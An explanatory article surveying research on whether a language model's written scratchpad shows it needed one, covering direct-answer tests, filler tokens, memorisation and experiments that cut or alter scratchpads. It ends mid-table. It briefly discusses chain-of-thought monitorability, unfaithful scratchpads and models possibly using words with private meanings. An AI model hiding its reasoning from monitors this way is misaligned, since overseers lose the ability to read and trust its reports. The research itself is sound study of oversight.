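# Does a language model's use of a scratchpad show that it could not solve the problem without one?

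## What is a scratchpad, and what might its use show?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, often writing intermediate steps first, such as the partial products of a multiplication. Researchers call these steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, but the two terms are interchangeable for the question of what such text shows.

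Someone who watches a model write out steps may infer that it could not have answered without them. We make the same inference when a friend reaches for paper to multiply 17 by 24. It can be wrong even about people, since a pupil may write out the working only because the teacher gives marks for it. For a language model, the inference's reliability depends on how the model produces text and how its developers trained it to write.

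### One token per pass

Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens (words, pieces of words, digits). The network turns each input token into a list of numbers, runs those numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token, which is added to the input before the next run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write this loop as a recursion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If $\mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the most probable token after $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model first writes $x_{n+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, then $x_{n+2} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_{n+1})$, and so on until the answer is complete.

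The fixed stack matters because results move up through it and towards later positions in the text, never back down. At each layer, the numbers at one position can draw on what the layer below computed for that position and earlier ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence in terms of circuits. A longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, and depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about memory. When a result appears near the top of the stack, few layers are left to use it, and it can return to the bottom only as written text.

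Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad for transformers in *Show Your Work*, which gives the example of adding 29 and 57. The model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; then the answer, 86. The scratchpad works as a memory because the carry stays in the text, where every later pass can read it. It also lets the model do more computation in sequence, because the second column gets its own forward passes, which start from the finished result of the first. Li and colleagues describe the gain more generally. Without written steps, depth limits how many operations a transformer can do one after another, and with *T* steps the number can rise to *T*. This argument leaves open how much a deep transformer can do in a single pass on a problem of ordinary size.

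Nye and colleagues also expected a scratchpad to reduce the build-up of small numerical errors from step to step, because each written token is a definite symbol and the model has to commit to, for example, "6, carry 1". These arguments do not apply to every possible network. Korbak and colleagues point to experimental architectures that can carry out more steps in sequence using the network's internal numbers, without writing words in between.

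### From worked sums to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues turned to scratchpads because large models could write working programs but could not predict what those programs would output. They left the network's design unchanged and added the intermediate steps of an algorithm to the training text. For addition, they trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on sums of up to eight digits. Models trained only on questions and answers failed even at the largest size. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved the task, and they improved steadily with scale on sums of nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in training. On polynomials, a model of 137 billion parameters with four examples in its prompt got 8.8% correct when the examples left out the steps and 20.1% when they included them.

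In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used no special training. They put eight worked solutions into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models they tested. They also tested two simpler explanations for the gain. In one variant the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and in the other it wrote the steps after the answer. Both scored about the same as prompting with no steps, so for those models the gain came from writing actual steps before the answer. Wei and colleagues still called it an open question what computation produced an answer.

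In both of these studies, researchers got the model to write out steps by training it or showing it examples. Reasoning models write steps without being asked, because developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens outputs that earn a reward), to write at length before answering. Korbak and colleagues note that nobody directly supervises the written steps during this phase, and that training shapes them through their contribution to a rewarded final answer. When a model writes a scratchpad for every question, a reader can infer little about a question from the presence of one.

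### Five claims that one transcript might support

Suppose a model receives the question "What is 17 × 24?", writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that 340 + 68 = 408, and then answers 408. A reader of that transcript might make any of these claims:

1. Use: the model wrote a scratchpad before its answer.
2. Benefit: on problems of this kind, the model is more often right with a scratchpad than with direct answers, that is, answers with no steps before them.
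3. Reliance: this answer would have been different had the content of the scratchpad been different.
4. Need: this model solves this problem with a scratchpad and fails without one, however anyone prompts it.
5. Impossibility: no transformer could solve the problem without one.

The transcript shows only that the model used a scratchpad. To show that the scratchpad helped, an experimenter has to run the model on many problems with and without it, then subtract one accuracy from the other. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) do this for eleven models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They call the result "CoT-necessity", a poor name for a difference between two averages. The difference varied as much between models as between tasks. Most of the models solved a simple elimination puzzle without a scratchpad, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did far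 better with one. Another task asked for the remainder when a product of long numbers is divided by 4. Most models gained a lot from a scratchpad there, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points. This task is easier than computing the full product, because the last two digits of each factor are enough to find the remainder.

Models often use a scratchpad without benefiting from it. On problems with a single step, Wei and colleagues found very small gains or losses, and their smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than with direct answers. When Nye and colleagues had only 374 programming problems to train on, their model predicted 5% of program outputs correctly with a scratchpad and 10% without. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a theory of why this might happen.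 They treat an answer as a choice among *N* possibilities and argue that the error of a direct choice grows as $N^{2/d}$, where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Steps replace the one large choice with several small ones of $m_1, m_2, \dots$ options, whose product is *N*, and the total error is then at most proportional to the sum of the terms $m_k^{2/d}$. If *d* = 6 and there are a thousand possible answers, one direct choice contributes 10 and three ten-way choices contribute about 6.5, so steps help. With eight possible answers, one direct choice contributes 2 and three two-way choices contribute about 3.8, and Nadgir and colleagues conclude that steps do harm on tasks this small. The inequality doesn't prove this, because the stepwise figure is only an upper limit on the error, but the losses on one-step problems make it believable.

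In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiplications with the instruction "Answer with only the integer." The model got every product right up to 126 × 126 and made its first error at 127 × 82, where it answered 10314 instead of 10414. If the model used no hidden scratchpad, as Sato's contrast with its "Thinking" mode implies, then writing out steps can't improve its score on two-digit products such as 17 × 24, because its direct answers are already all correct.

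Average accuracy cannot show whether a model relied on its scratchpad for a particular answer. If a model is right 60% of the time directly and 90% of the time with a scratchpad, it might have got as many as two thirds of those correct scratchpad answers without one. An improvement also doesn't prove that the scratchpad's content mattered, since extra text might help by its length alone, which Wei and colleagues tested by using dots. Reliance has to be tested by intervening on the scratchpad, for example by changing 68 to 78, letting the model continue, and checking whether it now answers 418.

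Reading the text is not enough to show this. In a transcript in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiplies 62 by 79. Its partial products, 558 and 4340, are correct, but it adds them to get 4858 instead of 4898 and gives 4858 as its answer. The model seems to have copied the wrong sum from the scratchpad, but the same internal error could have produced it in both places. Distinguishing the two would require altering the text to see whether the answer changes.

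A model can also rely on its scratchpad without benefiting from it, so the five claims do not quite form a series in which each implies the one before. GPT-5.2 might well answer 418 if its scratchpad were altered to contain a 78, although it answers 408 without a scratchpad. For the same reason, reliance does not establish need. It shows how the model reached this answer, but not whether it could have reached it another way.

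Showing that a model needs a scratchpad is hard, because it means showing that the model fails without one however it is asked. Sato tried five wordings of the same multiplication request on Qwen2.5, an earlier family of open models. The version with 14 billion parameters made no errors until the factors passed 26 with one wording and 43 with another. The smallest version failed at 1 × 1 with one wording but made no errors up to 10 × 10 with another. A failure to answer directly may therefore reflect the elicitation, meaning the prompting or training used to bring out what a model can do. More failed attempts make it more plausible that the model needs a scratchpad, but they can't prove it, since one reliable success without a scratchpad would refute the claim.

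Whether a scratchpad is needed also depends on both the model and the problem. The three largest Qwen2.5 versions had no trouble with factors as large as 24 under any of Sato's wordings, so they don't need a scratchpad for 17 × 24, and neither does GPT-5.2. The version with 7 billion parameters made its first mistakes with factors just below 24, so it's unclear whether it needs one for this product. A weaker model might need one, and its transcript could look just like GPT-5.2's.

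Showing that no network could solve a problem without a scratchpad takes a proof, however many models fail, because the claim also covers networks that nobody has built. The claim is false for 17 × 24. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and Nye and colleagues acknowledged that a transformer may be large enough to memorise all the answers up to a certain size. The known theorems concern families of problems whose inputs grow without limit, and those of Li and colleagues rest in part on unproved conjectures about computation. When He and colleagues erased the written steps of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82, but they treat the best score that any transformer could reach there without steps as unknown.

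### Whether the steps are true is another question

A scratchpad is faithful if it correctly represents the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is independent of whether the model relied on the scratchpad or needed it, though the three are easy to confuse. The lines about 340 and 68 might describe how the network arrived at 408, or they might present a textbook method when the network reached the answer some other way. A model could also write a faithful account that it did not need. Conversely, the theorems of He and colleagues on when written steps are indispensable do not require those steps to be faithful, or even legible to a human reader. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

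A correct scratchpad is not necessarily a faithful one, meaning one that accurately reports how the network reached its answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 scratchpads that had led to right answers and found the logic and mathematics sound in all but two. Researchers have to test faithfulness by other means, for instance by planting a cue to the answer in the prompt and checking whether the scratchpad mentions the cue's influence when the model follows it.

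### Why a model may write steps it does not need

The most obvious reason for a model to use a scratchpad is that it was told to. The prompt behind the 62 × 79 transcript sets out long multiplication in numbered stages and tells the model to follow that exact format. Li and colleagues note that simply telling a model to think step by step is enough to make it write out steps. A model that writes steps when told to shows that it can follow an instruction.

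Training on worked solutions has a similar effect, even without an instruction. Nye and colleagues trained their scratchpad models to add numbers of one to eight digits by reproducing text that included the carry lines. Such training rewards a model for writing out the steps for 3 + 4 as well as for a sum of eight-digit numbers.

Rewarding correct answers can then turn a model's occasional habit of writing out its working into a consistent one. In experiments reported in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers trained models on multiplication problems, giving the full working for only a fraction of them and just the answer for the rest. In some runs, the models' accuracy when sampling outputs at random jumped to roughly that fraction, as one would expect if they were right when they wrote the working and wrong when they did not. Reinforcement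 learning then raised accuracy on the most probable output from near zero to 100%, even where only a tenth of the training examples had included working. The working helped on those problems, but a reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model little incentive to omit working where it is useless. A penalty on length would add some incentive, but Korbak and colleagues worry that it could also teach models to skip steps that matter.

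Models sometimes write out steps they don't need. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers rewrote or sharply shortened scratchpads with little effect on accuracy. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, remark that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Dhoot and colleagues observed this in a more controlled setting. They planted a small calculation in the prompt whose result pointed to one of the answer options, and separately measured whether each model could do that calculation without writing. Models that could do so still mostly worked it out in the scratchpad.

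Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, when a model writes out its reasoning because it cannot complete the task otherwise, and propensity, when it does so because it tends to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training entrench the propensity. If they are right, a change in training could remove the written steps from tasks that don't require them without making the answers worse.

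## How well do models answer when they may not write anything first?

If models write out steps partly from habit, preventing them from doing so should leave accuracy unchanged on some tasks and lower it a lot on others. To find out which tasks are affected, an experimenter can make the model answer immediately and measure how often it is right. This is difficult in practice because models often write steps even when told not to, and a model that can do the task but gets the required format wrong receives the same score as one that can't do it.

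### The direct-answer test

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, describes a version of the test for mathematics. Each problem comes with an instruction to answer immediately: "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Before the test problem, the model sees ten others from the same set, presented as earlier turns of a conversation in which it gave the correct number. Unlike the eight examples in Wei and colleagues' prompts, these contain no working, so they show the model the format of the answer but not how to find it. The experimenter then starts the model's reply with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling, which makes the model very likely to write the answer next. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly. Some companies don't allow prefilling, so for their models Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question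 instead.

Prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's answer, prevents written reasoning more reliably than an instruction does. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran a similar test on 13 models. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write a row of numbers and then answer an arithmetic problem, about 60% of its replies contained explicit reasoning anyway. They discarded those replies, and 67.4% of the others were right. But the model tends to write out reasoning on the harder problems, so the remaining ones were easier than average. When they prefilled the answer, fewer than 1% of replies contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57 to 58%. Roughly ten points of the earlier score seem to have come from discarding hard problems. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't accept prefilling and reasoned in about 90% of its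 replies, so its score of 90.7% in the same test covers only the remaining tenth.

A direct answer can take more than one forward pass. The product of two four-digit numbers, for example, has seven or eight digits, which a model will usually write as several tokens. Even without intermediate steps, the model can then use the digits it has already written to help compute the rest.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems

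Greenblatt's main set has 907 problems, most of them easy by competition standards. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school competitions. One problem is to find the area of an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. A pupil might notice that 30, 40 and 50 are the sides of a right-angled triangle, then calculate a height of 24 cm, a shorter base of 14 cm and an area of 768 cm². Opus 4.5 gave the right answer without writing any of these steps, in a run where the prompt stated the problem five times.

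When each problem was stated once, Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the set without writing anything first. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, it solved 90.6%, a gain of 45.4 percentage points.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American mathematics exam. When the prompt stated each problem five times, the model solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes. Nobody timed students to check these estimates, but the scores for direct answers do fall smoothly as the estimates rise.

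### Stating the problem five times

Greenblatt then changed the prompt, still without letting the model write out steps. Stating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.2%. Stating it once and adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised the score to 51.0%. Gains this large would arise by chance less than once in a million trials. Rows of dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked about as well as the numbers.

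Text that carries no information can help because a longer input allows more parallel computation. Repeating the problem may also help in another way. When the model processes the opening of the first copy, it does not yet have access to the question at the end. By the time it reaches the second copy, it has access to the whole problem.

Greenblatt's tests on Opus 4.5 showed that the filler tokens themselves were responsible for the gain. A reader of the post had suggested that the wording of the prompt raised accuracy by signaling that a correct answer is expected. Deleting the sentence that explained the filler left accuracy at 50.4%, and calling the numbers "distractor tokens" left it at 51.1%. When the prompt promised filler but didn't include any, accuracy was 45.8%, barely above the starting point.

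How the model uses the filler is less clear. On multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped Opus 4.5 by 8.9 points when it came after the question but by only 1.6 when it came before, which fits the idea that the model works on the question in the extra space. But in one experiment on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, they blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text. Filler had raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% with the block in place. The model could not have worked on the question at those positions, so at least some of the gain in that setting has another cause.

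Greenblatt's second set consists of 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. In the comparison across models, Opus 4.5 went from 46.8% to 59.8% with ten statements of the problem, and to 58.7% with filler up to 100. Many models gained much less, or nothing, as this selection from Greenblatt shows (all figures are percentages correct without steps):

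| Model | Competition: stated once | Stated 5 times | Filler to 300 | Arithmetic: stated once | Stated 10 times | Filler to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1–47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 24.8 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
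| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no reliable gain from either method on either set. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus. Repetition raised its score on the competition problems from 19.2% to 21.9%. The lack of gain in earlier models fits the older result of Wei and colleagues, who found that rows of dots did not help their models. But some recent models, such as GPT-5.1, also showed no reliable gain.

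Repetition helped Google's Gemini 3 Pro on both sets, and filler helped it on the competition problems, but filler cut its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%. Greenblatt does not explain the drop. Baherwani and colleagues found a larger one in another model, Qwen3.5-397B. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to near zero, and it wrote at great length instead of giving short answers. Something similar may have happened to Gemini, though that is a guess.

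### What two averages imply about single problems

The benefit of 45.4 points doesn't show how many of the problems that Opus 4.5 solved with a scratchpad it could also solve without one, but the two accuracies do set limits. Let *D* be the share of problems solved directly and *S* the share solved with a scratchpad. The share solved both ways can't exceed *D*, the smaller of the two. It also can't be less than *D* + *S* − 1, because two groups that add up to more than the whole set must overlap by at least the excess:

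$$D + S - 1 \;\le\; \text{share solved both ways} \;\le\; D$$

Opus 4.5 solved between 35.8% (45.2 + 90.6 − 100) and 45.2% of the set both directly and with a scratchpad. Dividing these limits by 90.6% shows that it also solved between 39.5% and 49.9% of its scratchpad successes directly. With the direct score from the prompt that states the problem five times, that share is between 46.1% and 56.5%.

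The true figure is probably near the top of each range. The bottom would be right only if Opus 4.5 had solved, without a scratchpad, all of the 85 or so problems that it got wrong with one. The answer key is probably wrong for some of those problems, since Greenblatt puts its accuracy at under 98%, and a model that reasons correctly would be marked wrong on them with or without a scratchpad. So a better prompt was enough for Opus 4.5 to solve, without a scratchpad, about half of the problems that it solved with one.

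The measured need for a scratchpad thus shrinks when the prompt is better at eliciting direct answers. With the single-statement prompt, between 50.1% and 60.5% of the scratchpad successes seem to have needed the scratchpad. With five statements, the figure is between 43.5% and 53.9%. These ranges overlap, so the averages alone can't prove that the number of such problems fell. But a problem doesn't need a scratchpad if the model reliably solves it directly under either prompt. Trying more prompts can therefore only reduce the number of problems that seem to need one, so the figure for any one prompt is an upper estimate.

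### Remembered answers and lucky ones

A model may give a correct direct answer because it has seen the problem before. Greenblatt first tried well-known problem sets, including past AIME papers and the MATH dataset, and found that Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of the problems correctly without a scratchpad. Its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which pointed to memorisation, because a model that computes its answers should do worse on harder problems. Anyone who used those sets to measure the benefit of a scratchpad would find very little, and might wrongly conclude that the model can do competition mathematics without writing out any working.

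Greenblatt tried to avoid this with the set of 907 problems. Most of the answers don't appear next to the questions in the original documents, and about 40 problems come from a contest held after the model's training data ended. Greenblatt still thinks most of the problems were in the training text, and doesn't rule out some effect on the results. The best evidence that memory played only a small part is that accuracy declines smoothly as the problems get harder.

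Lucky guesses also inflate direct scores, especially when there are few possible answers. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/m$. On two-way questions, a model that knows only 20% of the answers will score 60% on average, because it guesses half of the remaining 80% correctly. Blind guessing almost never produces the product of two four-digit numbers. Competition problems fall in between because many of them have small whole numbers as answers, so luck may account for some of the 10.9% that GPT-3.5 got right.

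Testing whether a model can solve a particular problem without a scratchpad takes more than one attempt. If the model samples its answers at random and gets the problem right one time in ten, that result doesn't show that it can reliably solve the problem without a scratchpad.

### Steps that move into the answer

Reasoning models usually write their scratchpad in a separate section, between opening and closing markers, and then write a reply for the user. A model can still write steps in its reply when this section is switched off, so switching it off is not enough to test whether the model can answer directly.

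*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tests an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers filled the model's thinking section with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", closed the section, and let the model continue. On two sets of formal proofs, the model did about as well as with its full thinking section, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, it scored 51.3% without the full thinking section and 28.9% with it, under a limit of 700 tokens.

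None of these are direct answers, because the model writes a step-by-step solution after the empty thinking section, and 700 tokens is enough for a long one. A formal proof is itself a chain of steps, so the model cannot give the answer without writing them. The comparison at 700 tokens also puts the thinking mode at a disadvantage, because Ma and colleagues cut the model off at the limit and forced it to give a final answer from an unfinished search. With about 3,500 tokens, the thinking mode was more accurate on a single attempt. On a programming benchmark, skipping the thinking section barely reduced the number of tokens the model wrote. The experiment shows that problems often don't require a long search with backtracking, and that a short written solution can be enough. It doesn't show whether the model could have answered without writing any steps.

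*AdaptThink* (2025) uses an even simpler version, in which the model's first token is the marker that closes the thinking section. Thinking notably improved results only on the hard problems in MATH500, which has five difficulty levels. Here too, the model still wrote out a solution, so the result compares long working with short working.

A stricter way to keep steps out of the reply is to make the model answer through a form with a single field for a number. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) does this in its tests on tax problems. A reasoning model can still work through the problem in its thinking section before it fills in the form, and the paper notes that for several models, nobody outside the company can turn thinking off. According to Moonshot AI's *models overview*, the company's Kimi K3 always reasons, and users can only choose how much. Nobody can therefore run the direct-answer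 test on K3, at least through that service.

### A score far below guessing

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make the most dramatic claim that a model needs its scratchpad. They asked Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 3% when told to answer with just the label and 79% when asked for steps. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, the figures were 2% and 96%. They concluded that the model is "fundamentally CoT-dependent" and can't function without step-by-step prompting.

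By far the most likely explanation for a score of 3% on questions with two possible answers is that most of the model's replies contained no label that the scoring program could find. Random guessing would get about half the questions right, and its chance of getting three or fewer out of 100 is below one in a trillion trillion. Nor can the model have picked the wrong label on 97 sentences out of 100, because it would have had to identify the right label and give the other. Reversing its answers would then score 97%, well above its result with steps.

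Basu and Chakraborty don't state how they scored replies without an answer, what limit they set on the length of replies, or whether they turned Kimi's thinking mode off. Their program looks for the last sentiment word in a reply, or the last number if the problem is mathematical. An empty reply has neither, so it would presumably count as wrong. An early version of the program scored Claude Opus incorrectly on a task of sorting news articles by topic, giving it an accuracy of 27%. After a correction, the figure was 86%.

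Kimi's replies could plausibly have been empty, because the model thinks by default and can run out of tokens before it answers. An edition of Moonshot AI's *models overview* that covers K2.5 describes a setting that turns thinking off, but the user has to choose it. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, one user described asking K2.5 whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, with a limit of 329 tokens. The model used all of them in its thinking section, where it had already written that 9.9 was the answer, and the reply was blank. An experimenter who expects a one-word answer might well set a low limit and get only blank replies. That would produce the kind of score seen in the study, though nobody has shown that it happened there.

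Basu and Chakraborty considered whether the format was to blame. They tried three increasingly strict versions of the instructions on how to format the answer, and Kimi scored 0% on both tasks with all three. This doesn't rule out a format problem, because rewording the request can't help if the reply ends before it reaches the answer. A better check would have been to turn thinking off, raise the length limit and count blank replies separately from wrong ones.

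Baherwani and colleagues did turn reasoning off. They gave Kimi K2.5 ten examples and the start of the answer, and it got 92.0% of 1,000 four-digit multiplications right without writing any steps. A model that can do this can very likely tell whether a reviewer liked a film. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't infer Kimi's true score on film reviews from its multiplication score. But the result refutes the general claim that Kimi can't answer without writing steps first, and its 3% on film reviews isn't evidence that it can't judge sentiment.

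Other results from the same study raise similar doubts. Basu and Chakraborty report that Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra scored 43% on GSM8K with steps, a gain of 43 points, so its direct score was about 0%. For gpt-oss-120b, they report a gain of 76 points on multiple-choice medical questions, which implies a direct score of at most 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. Yet the same model often replied with a single letter even when they asked it for steps.

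A format failure can also look like inability, even in a careful study. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B correctly answered 0.0% of a thousand four-digit multiplication problems when the prompt had no examples, and 90.6% when it had ten. The model can't have learned to multiply from ten questions with bare answers, so it probably learned what kind of reply to give. The same model reached 99.3% on the same problems when the researchers used a commercial service instead of running it themselves. The first result alone would have suggested that the model needed a scratchpad for every problem.

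### Where steps help and where they hurt

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, the best-known comparison across tasks, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled results from more than a hundred papers and ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Scratchpads helped a lot on mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam-style set, direct answers were about as accurate as those written with a scratchpad unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

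A later study of nine models, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), reports that scratchpad-like steps can help with a wider range of tasks: mathematics and science, calendar planning, navigation, spatial reasoning and two new sets of NP-hard problems (problems with no known method that stays fast as they grow). Planning a route or fitting meetings into a calendar is like algebra in that each choice limits the next, so a written record of earlier choices is useful.

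The figures from the more recent studies fit this pattern. Where a study reports only the score without a scratchpad, a scratchpad can't add more than the difference between that score and 100%.

| Task | Model | Benefit of a scratchpad (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems | DeepSeek-V3.2 | +55 | Basu and Chakraborty |
| Easy competition problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | +45.4 (+39.4 with the problem stated five times) | Greenblatt |
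| Arithmetic with 5–7 operations | Kimi K2.5 | at most +76.6 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Four-digit multiplication | Kimi K2.5 | at most +8.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Four-digit multiplication | Qwen3.5-397B | at most +0.7 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Sentiment of film reviews | gpt-oss-120b | +6 | Basu and Chakraborty |
| Sentiment of film reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1 | Basu and Chakraborty |
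| Sentiment of film reviews | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5 | Basu and Chakraborty |

The rows from Basu and Chakraborty warrant some caution after what happened with Kimi, but the direct scores those rows imply for these models are at least believable.

The difference between the two kinds of arithmetic in the table is more informative than the difference between mathematics and sentiment. Kimi K2.5 gets 92.0% of four-digit products right directly but only 23.4% of the nested expressions, even though the numbers in the expressions have at most two digits. Twelve of the 13 models that Baherwani and colleagues tested did better on multiplication. A plausible reason is that a network can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel, whereas the outer operations in a nested expression need the results of the inner ones. If so, the number of steps that must happen in order is a better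 guide to how much a scratchpad will help than the label "mathematics", which is too coarse.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the problem. According to Baherwani and colleagues, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without reasoning, but current models can't do five-digit multiplication unless they write out steps. The one exception among the 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 98.5% on four-digit multiplication and 99.8% on the nested expressions. It doesn't accept prefilling, so discarded replies may have inflated both figures. If the figures are even roughly right, the newest model has almost nothing to gain from a scratchpad on tasks where most models still benefit from one. Counting the variables in a short piece of code is easier, and most of the leading models do it almost perfectly without writing anything first.

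On some tasks, writing steps lowers accuracy. The losses on film reviews in the table are small, and the direct scores come from only 100 sentences, so DeepSeek-V3.2's one-point loss is too small to be meaningful and Claude Opus 4.6's five-point loss is borderline. Basu and Chakraborty found a clearer loss in another experiment on DeepSeek-V3.2. With an ordinary request to think in steps, it labelled 95% of the reviews correctly, about the same as with direct answers. When they asked it to break down the signs of sentiment one by one, it got 76%, roughly 20 points lower than with direct answers. The tone of a review depends on the whole sentence, and a model that lists the kind words and the harsh words separately may end up counting them instead of interpreting the sentence.

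## Did the answer depend on the steps that were written?

Average scores can't show whether a model relied on its scratchpad for a particular answer, so experimenters change the written steps and check whether the answer changes too. The result is hard to interpret because a model that used the steps may still give the same answer after an edit, and an edit may change the answer merely by disrupting the model's processing.

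### Four ways to change a scratchpad

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's scratchpads in four ways. The model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, with scratchpads that averaged four sentences. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what percentage of the whole population own at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose the right option, 7.2%.

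One change was to cut the scratchpad short. Lanham and colleagues kept none of it, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer is the same wherever the scratchpad is cut, the missing sentences did not affect the answer. They call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it when its conclusion was already inevitable. If the answer changes, the missing sentences were not post-hoc.

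Another way to test whether the answer depends on the written steps is to plant a mistake in them. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. In the television example, the error changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues remark that the model often picks the option nearest to its result, but here 7.2% was slightly nearer. If the model had picked 7.2%, its answer would have looked unaffected even though the mistake had changed the calculation. A multiple-choice format can therefore hide a model's reliance on its written steps.

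Replacing the whole scratchpad with dots, much as Wei and colleagues had done, tests whether its length alone helps. The dots didn't raise accuracy, however many there were, and they lowered it slightly on some sets. Length therefore doesn't explain the scratchpad's benefit for the 2023 model, though filler does help some later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

The last change was to reword the text. A model's choice of words or punctuation might carry information that no human reader would notice. To check, Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the beginning of the scratchpad without seeing the question, and then had the first model continue from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit seems to come from what the sentences mean. The researchers paraphrased only the beginning because the model's answer nearly always appears near the end, and a paraphrase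 of the whole text would have included it.

### Relying on steps that bring no gain

To compare the eight sets, Lanham and colleagues reduced the results of cutting to one number. Let $m(x)$ be the share of cases in which the model still gives its original answer when it sees only a fraction $x$ of its scratchpad. Plotted against $x$, this share forms a curve that rises to 1 when the scratchpad is complete. The score is the area over the curve:

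$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

The score is the area over the curve, computed separately for scratchpads of each length and then averaged, with more weight on common lengths. A score of 0 means the model gives the same answer wherever the scratchpad is cut off. Suppose the model gives its original answer in 40% of cases with none of the scratchpad, and this share rises linearly to 100% with the full scratchpad. The region over the curve is then a triangle, so the score is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. For planted mistakes, $x$ is the fraction of the text that comes before the mistake.

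The accuracies below belong to a model from 2023 and are now of historical interest, but the relation between the columns still matters.

| Question set | % correct without a scratchpad | % correct with one | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
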